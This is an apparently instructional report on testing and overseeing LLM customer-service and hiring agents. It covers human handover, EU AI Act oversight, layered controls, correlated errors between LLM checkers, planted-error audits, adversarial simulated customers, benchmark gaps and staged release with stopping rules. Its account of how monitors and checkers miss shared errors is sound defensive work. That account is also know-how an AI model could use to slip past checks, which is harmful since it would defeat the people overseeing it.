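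Context can also get lost when a case returns to the agent. One tutor in the LearnLM trial said that when a pupil she had already helped came back, the model couldn't greet them as someone familiar, because its prompt contained nothing about earlier sessions. On a helpdesk, an agent without a record of the clerk's decision could contradict it the next time the customer writes.

Even a complete handover does not help if nobody is responsible for the queue it reaches. The technical team may assume customer service is watching the queue, while customer service assumes the queue is only for software faults. As with a school's safeguarding alerts, the queue needs a named person on each shift and a deputy who takes any case left unanswered. The agent should not tell the customer that a colleague is dealing with her request until one has accepted it. If nobody does, the software can offer her a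 call-back at a stated time.

The person who accepts the case also needs the authority to resolve it. If a clerk can refund only $100, a customer owed $380 has to wait for a second handover. The airline could send such cases directly to someone with a higher limit. It could also let the clerk make urgent changes that are easy to reverse, such as holding a seat while a supervisor decides. The airline should record when a person first answered and when the problem was solved, because a quick answer from someone who can't help would otherwise look like a success.

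### The EU's human-oversight duty

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high risk, including some used in employment and education. *Better together*, an article on oversight and fairness under the Act, explains that Article 14 is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand and respond to anomalies in a system's output. At the hospital, a recruiter would need to be able to notice that the agent was rejecting every CV with a particular layout, and intervene.

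The duty does not yet apply. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), an amendment published on 24 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems in employment and education from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, because technical standards were late and companies needed more guidance.

The same amendment weakened a more general duty to train staff. Companies that supply or use AI originally had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They now have to help staff develop that literacy, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. This matters for oversight because a recruiter who has never seen the agent make a mistake may not know what to look for.

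Some agents used in schools may not count as high risk. Software that decides who gets a place affects a pupil's future more directly than a tutor that gives hints about an equation. The airline's refund agent would probably not count as high risk. The European Commission published draft guidelines on classification in May 2026 and has until August 2027 to publish the final version.

Gaudeul and colleagues point out that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing. An employer might try to get around this by having a recruiter approve each rejection with a click, but that would do little for applicants. The EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising Gaudeul and colleagues' research, concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination. To protect applicants, the hospital would also have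 to check how often its recruiters correct the agent's mistakes, including wrongful rejections.

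## Choosing a set of controls and testing it

Of the refund agent's three ranked failures, the missed emergency comes first, the wrong booking second and the false refund rule third. For each one, the airline needs a control that makes the failure rarer, one that notices when it happens anyway, and one that limits or repairs the harm. Customers also pay for these controls, through false blocks and longer waits. A possible plan looks like this (all figures invented):

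| Failure | Prevent | Detect | Repair | False blocks and delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a medical emergency | Code looks for phrases such as "chest pain" before the LLM replies, and shows the emergency number | A classifier reads the whole chat for signs that the phrase list missed, and alerts a clerk | The clerk phones the customer and, if necessary, an ambulance | 100 false alarms a month, each costing the customer an extra message and a clerk three minutes |
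| Refunds the wrong booking | The customer approves the flight, passengers and amount on a button | The airline emails every passenger on the booking | The airline holds the seat for an hour and reinstates the trip if someone objects | An extra click and an hour's wait for 5,000 customers, 50 of whom overlook the button and have to come back |
| States a false refund rule | Staff delete withdrawn pages and give every policy page an expiry date | A grounding check compares replies with the approved rules | The airline corrects everyone who received the false rule and repays those who relied on it | 1,990 false blocks a month, and a few seconds' wait for replies about refunds |

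The agent misses one emergency every two months, so the airline would get 200 false alarms for each emergency it would otherwise have missed. That ratio is acceptable because the alarms take up only five hours of staff time a month and death is irreversible. It would be far too high for a control that prevented wrong seat assignments.

Prevention can make a detection control look worse. Deleting the withdrawn page removes 100 of the 500 false replies a month. The filter then catches 360 of the remaining 400 but still flags about 1,990 sound replies, so the share of flagged replies that are actually false falls from 18% to 15%. A manager who judged the filter by that share would think it had got worse, although fewer customers now read a false rule.

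Some failures are best prevented by not letting the agent take the action at all. One example is a fraudulent refund to a card that the person in the chat has just supplied. A fraudster would approve the confirmation screen himself, the payment would look normal, and the money could be gone before the real buyer noticed. The airline should therefore build the refund tool without a field for a card number, so that it can pay only the card that bought the ticket. A customer whose card has expired would have to wait for a clerk. If this affects 100 customers a month and each takes ten minutes, clerks would spend about 17 hours a month on these refunds.

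### When two controls miss the same errors

Suppose the filter misses 10% of the 500 false replies, and a person who reviews every reply misses 20%. If their errors are independent, the reviewer misses 20% of the 50 that got past the filter, and ten false replies reach customers. But the 100 false replies she misses in total could include all 50 that the filter missed. In that case she would catch only false replies that the filter had also caught, and all 50 would reach customers.

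The airline can't tell from the two miss rates which of these is closer to the truth, so it has to run both controls on the same errors and count how many get past both. Some overlap is likely because a subtly worded reply is hard for either control to check. The overlap will be larger if both controls rely on the same withdrawn page, or if the reviewer sees that the filter has passed a reply and reads it less carefully.

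False blocks also accumulate. If three filters each independently block 2% of sound replies by mistake, together they block 5.9%, or about 5,850 a month.

Having people review all 100,000 replies would take more than 30 clerks, so a second layer is often an LLM. Using the agent's own model is convenient, but the checker may then make the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose a ticket is refundable "up to one day before departure", by which the airline means 24 hours. The agent tells a customer whose flight leaves at 8 a.m. on Tuesday that she has until the end of Monday. A checker running on the same model may interpret the rule the same way and approve the reply.

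*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar different models' errors are. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company and between more accurate models. When one model graded others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, especially ones from its own company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

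Taking a vote among models may not help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. Multiple-choice questions probably exaggerate the problem, because they often include a tempting wrong answer.

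Models that check agents' work may share fewer mistakes. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared the mistakes of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as checkers. On average, their errors overlapped by 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. This low overlap doesn't establish that their errors are independent. If two independent checkers were each wrong on 20% of cases, both would be wrong on about 11% of the cases that at least one got wrong, so the measured overlap may be higher than chance would produce.

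A checker from another supplier is therefore worth trying, but the airline shouldn't expect the full theoretical benefit. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study of software in which combining models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the models had failed independently. If the same held for the airline, the second layer would stop fewer than 20 of the 50 replies the filter missed, rather than 40. Controls that work in different ways are more promising. Code that compares a promised refund with the amount in the booking record can't misread the fare rules, because it doesn't interpret any text.

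### Planted errors

The first test, before launch, is to plant known errors and count how many the controls catch. Engineers can put the withdrawn page back into a test copy of the document store, make the refund tool time out after it has paid, and send the agent messages that describe emergencies. They should take many of the errors from real transcripts, because detectors do much better on errors an LLM wrote for a test than on real ones. The test also needs a copy of each case without the error.

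Boston and colleagues' audit experiment shows why the twin matters. They invented documents for 120 companies and, for 100 of them, made a second version with one planted error, such as a wrong total or dates in an impossible order. They ran the system on both versions for those 100 companies and on the clean version for the other 20, making 220 runs. The system had two faults in how its parts were connected. It identified each document's type but didn't pass this on, so the next step treated every document as an invoice. The step meant to compare documents received nothing to compare.

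These defects completely hid the planted errors, and the system reported no problems in any document. One of the researchers' monitors raised about 46 findings per run with or without a planted error. A tester who ran only the documents with errors could easily have concluded that this monitor was catching them. The researchers chose a system with known defects, so the experiment shows that this masking can happen but not how common it is. Defects that affect only some documents would hide fewer errors.

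Fixed severity rules then sent about 2% of the monitors' findings to people. This saved a lot of reading, but the rules applied to each finding separately and didn't account for how often it recurred. So 10,057 findings that pointed to the invoice defect went to automated tracking because each one looked minor. The airline should also alert an engineer when the same minor finding appears in every conversation.

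A simple test for integration defects starts with an absurd error. If the grounding check passes an agent's draft with a refund of ten times the fare, the check is probably not receiving the draft or the fare rules. Testing subtle errors is pointless until an engineer has fixed the missing input.

### Simulated customers

The next test uses simulated customers to find errors that nobody thought to plant. Engineers can instruct the LLM that plays the customer to be hurried, confused or annoyed. *ECom-Bench* (2025) tried eight combinations of such traits on a shopping support agent built on GPT-4o, including these:

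| Simulated customer | Success in one attempt | Success in all three |
|---|---|---|
| Calm, patient and clear | 58.3% | 30% |
| Angry, patient and clear | 55.0% | 30% |
| Calm, impatient and clear | 48.1% | 20% |
| Calm, patient and vague | 45.0% | 20% |
| Angry, impatient and vague | 40.0% | 10% |

Anger alone made little difference, while impatience and vagueness lowered success much more. The test had only 20 tasks, which the researchers picked because personality strongly affected them. GPT-4o is also now an old model. *AgentWorld* (2026) describes generating hundreds of varied simulated customers by drawing random scores for five personality traits and adding other traits, such as patience.

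An agent may also have weaknesses that no preset personality reveals. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for searching for them. An LLM reads conversations with the agent, identifies a possible weakness and rewrites the customer's personality to exploit it. Other models check that the new customer still wants the same thing and that the task is still possible. After several rounds, the researchers test the most difficult personality on new tasks.

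With these customers, GPT-5.4's success on airline tasks fell from 86.7% to 76.7%, and on telecom tasks from 81.5% to 56.2%. Success fell in all 28 combinations of seven agents and four kinds of task, by a median of 22.9 percentage points. The difficult customers often gave little information, added requests one at a time or didn't correct the agent's wrong assumptions. Agents then tended to accept claims without checking them, overlook some of the options or act as if they lacked a tool.

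These figures don't predict an agent's success with ordinary customers, because the method searches for difficult ones. The size of the effect also depends on the model that plays the customer. When the researchers gave the same telecom personality to DeepSeek V4 Flash or Claude Sonnet 5 instead of GPT-5.4, success fell by only four to five points.

Simulated customers also make mistakes, so staff have to read the failed conversations before they blame the agent. Xie and colleagues found a simulator error that affected the task in 244 of 872 conversations from *τ-Trait*, another test with difficult customers. Their own method did much better. People checked 150 failures that it had accepted as valid and found an identifiable agent error in 143.

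Real people also behave differently from simulated customers. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), people in four countries completed 18 of the retail tasks in *τ-bench* with a GPT-4o agent. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of US participants on tasks where it had always failed with simulated customers, and with only 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation. Part of the first gap may be chance, because the researchers sorted the tasks by just five simulated runs each, and an agent can fail five times at a task it sometimes completes.

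The differences between groups are more worrying. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second group had only 22 participants. A test with simulated customers who all write the same way would miss this gap. The airline should therefore pay a varied group of people to try the agent on invented bookings before it handles real ones.

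Testing should also include asking the people involved whether the agent helped them. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), simulated shoppers completed about as many tasks as human shoppers, but LLM judges overestimated how satisfied people were.

### What public benchmarks leave out

Engineers can save work by using a public benchmark, but its tasks may contain errors or leave out important rules. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in *τ-bench*, because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answers or ambiguous instructions. Agents' accuracy was much higher on the 26 tasks than on the full set. Errors in the tasks therefore caused some of the agent failures reported on this benchmark.

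*τ³-bench*, a later version, corrects known errors. Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, examined how well its airline tasks cover the policy. They had LLM judges decide which rules the customer's request would break in each task. Depending on the judge, only 31% to 46% of the rules would be broken by the request in at least three of the 50 tasks. The expected answers usually gave only the final outcome and left out steps such as asking for confirmation, so an agent could pass without following the whole procedure.

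The gap between 31% and 46% shows how much such an audit depends on its judge. The judges' scores agreed moderately to strongly with those of one human annotator, who rated 50 tasks from other test sets. The audit also counts only requests that break a rule. An airline needs to test permitted requests just as thoroughly, since GPT-5.4 was much better at refusing forbidden changes than at making permitted ones.

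The airline can write its own cases by going through its policy rule by rule. For the rule that insurance covers illness, one customer could be ill and insured, another ill but uninsured, and a third unsure whether she has insurance. The expected result should include the steps the agent must take, such as looking up the insurance and getting an explicit yes.

### Reliability and capability

An airline may still need much of this testing even if it uses a stronger model. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents using 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They checked whether each agent got the same result in repeated runs, coped with tool faults and rewording, and could tell when it was likely to be wrong. Over 24 months, accuracy improved much faster than overall reliability, which improved moderately on customer-service tasks and barely at all on general tasks such as web research.

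Most agents handled tool failures and changes in data format better than reworded requests. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The newest models broke far fewer safety rules, such as the requirement to verify a customer's identity. The overall reliability score doesn't include this improvement because the researchers report safety separately, so that rare but severe failures aren't lost in an average. Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation.

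Rabanser and colleagues concede that a model that never failed would also be reliable, but current agents are far from that. Their evidence is limited to two benchmarks and one agent design for each, and an LLM judged the safety violations. For the airline, that evidence supports testing reliability directly instead of inferring it from a model's accuracy. They also argue that an agent needs to be more reliable when it acts alone. An agent that is right 90% of the time could usefully draft replies for clerks, but would be a poor choice for issuing refunds on its own.

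### Running unseen beside staff

After these tests, the airline can run the agent on real requests without showing its output to customers or staff. The agent reads each message, looks up the booking, and drafts a reply and a tool call. The software records both without sending the reply or making the call, and a clerk handles the request as usual.

Suppose the agent and the clerks disagree on 60 of 2,000 refund requests. A supervisor reviews the 60 without knowing who made which decision. She finds that the agent was wrong in 25 cases and the clerk in 30, and that the policy was unclear in five. If the airline had assumed that the clerks were always right, it would have counted all 60 as agent errors. The supervisor should also check a sample of the cases where the agent and the clerk agreed, because both may have followed an outdated rule.

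This test uses real requests, so it includes questions and languages that the engineers didn't expect. But the customer answers the clerk and never sees the agent's draft, so the airline can compare only one step at a time. It can't find out whether customers would understand the agent's confirmation screen or give up on it. The airline also has to make sure that it's allowed to send customers' messages to the LLM's supplier for this purpose.

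The hospital could test its hiring agent in the same way while recruiters assess every application themselves. No applicant would lose an interview because of the test, and the hospital would learn which good applicants the agent would have rejected.

### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the agent makes no wrong refunds in 300 of these unseen tests. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of 300 correct results in a row would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. The clean result is good evidence that the rate is not much above 1%, but it doesn't rule out a rate of 1%, which would mean 50 wrong refunds in a month with 5,000 refunds.

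The general rule is that if no failure occurs in n tests, the upper limit of the failure rate at 95% confidence is about 3/n:

| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Wrong refunds a month |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 50 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |

Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30, but also advises checking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. If nobody checks whether the airline's payments went to the right person, 300 tests without a reported failure prove very little. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a formula that also works for other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, 300 tests without a failure still allow an error rate of up to about 1.5%, or 76 wrong refunds a month.

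The tests also have to be separate cases that resemble real requests. Running 30 cases ten times each produces 300 results but gives little evidence about requests unlike those 30. If one of 300 separate tests fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 1.6%. Engineers who then fix the fault need new cases to show that the rate has fallen, because they have adapted the agent to the old ones.

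Random testing is impractical for very rare failures. The airline would need 600,000 conversations without a miss, which is six months of traffic, to show that the agent misses an emergency in at most one conversation in 200,000. Writing 300 varied messages that describe emergencies is far quicker. If the alarm catches them all, it probably misses less than about 1% of emergencies like those.

### A limited release with a stopping rule

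The airline can now let the agent handle refunds for a random fifth of its customers, about 1,000 refunds a month. Random selection matters because an agent that works only during quiet hours never has to deal with a storm. Staff should check every refund during this period, because silent failures would otherwise make the agent look safe. At three minutes each, the checks take about 50 hours a month.

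Before the release, the airline should write down which failures would make it stop the agent. It could switch the agent off immediately after one missed emergency or one disclosure of another passenger's data, and pause it at the third wrong refund in the first 1,000. If the true rate of wrong refunds is one in 1,000, this rule has about an 8% chance of pausing the agent unnecessarily. If the rate is one in 100, the rule will almost certainly pause the agent, on average after about 300 refunds. Pausing at the first wrong refund would protect customers sooner, but it would also pause an agent with the lower error rate about 63% of the time.

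Without a written rule, a manager who has already announced the launch can easily explain away each error as unusual. Somebody on every shift needs the authority to switch the agent off, and enough clerks must be available to take over its work. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that companies also set minimum levels of consistency and safety that an agent must reach before it leaves a pilot.

The release may have to last longer for small groups. If 2% of refunds are for Vietnamese speakers, the first 1,000 refunds include only 20 for this group. Even if all 20 are correct, the group's error rate could still be as high as 14%. Staff can keep checking every refund for Vietnamese speakers after the airline relaxes the checks for other customers.

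### What to test again after a change

A test result applies to the version that the airline tested. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests at regular intervals, because databases, tools and documents change even when nobody edits the agent. How much to repeat depends on the change:

| Change | What may go wrong | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Any reply or tool call may change, and old filter thresholds and confidence scores may no longer fit | All the tests, ending with a new limited release |
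| The agent's instructions | A sentence about refunds may affect how the agent handles emergencies | Planted errors and simulated customers for every kind of request, several times each |
| The refund policy | The document store, the checks and the test answers may still contain the old rule | The test answers first, then cases on both sides of the new rule |
| A tool | The agent may misread a new field or error message | Timeouts, rejected payments and repeated calls |
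| A filter or its threshold | It may block more sound replies or overlap more with another control | Planted errors and their clean twins, with all the controls switched on |

A policy change can leave two rules in force at once. Suppose the airline charges a $50 cancellation fee only on tickets sold from 1 July. An agent that quotes the new rule to everyone would overcharge customers who bought in June. The test cases should include tickets from both months, and the grounding check needs both rules with their dates.

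Engineers should run the old and new versions on the same cases and compare the results case by case. If each version passes 90 of 100 cases, the new one may have fixed six failures and introduced six others. A newly missed emergency would be a good reason to keep the old version, even if the new one passed more cases overall. The airline should also keep the old version ready so that it can switch back within minutes.

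Suppliers sometimes update a model without changing its name. To detect this, the airline can run a small fixed set of cases every day and investigate when the results change. It should hide some of these cases from the engineers who write the agent's instructions, because they could otherwise adjust the instructions to pass the test without improving the agent on other cases.
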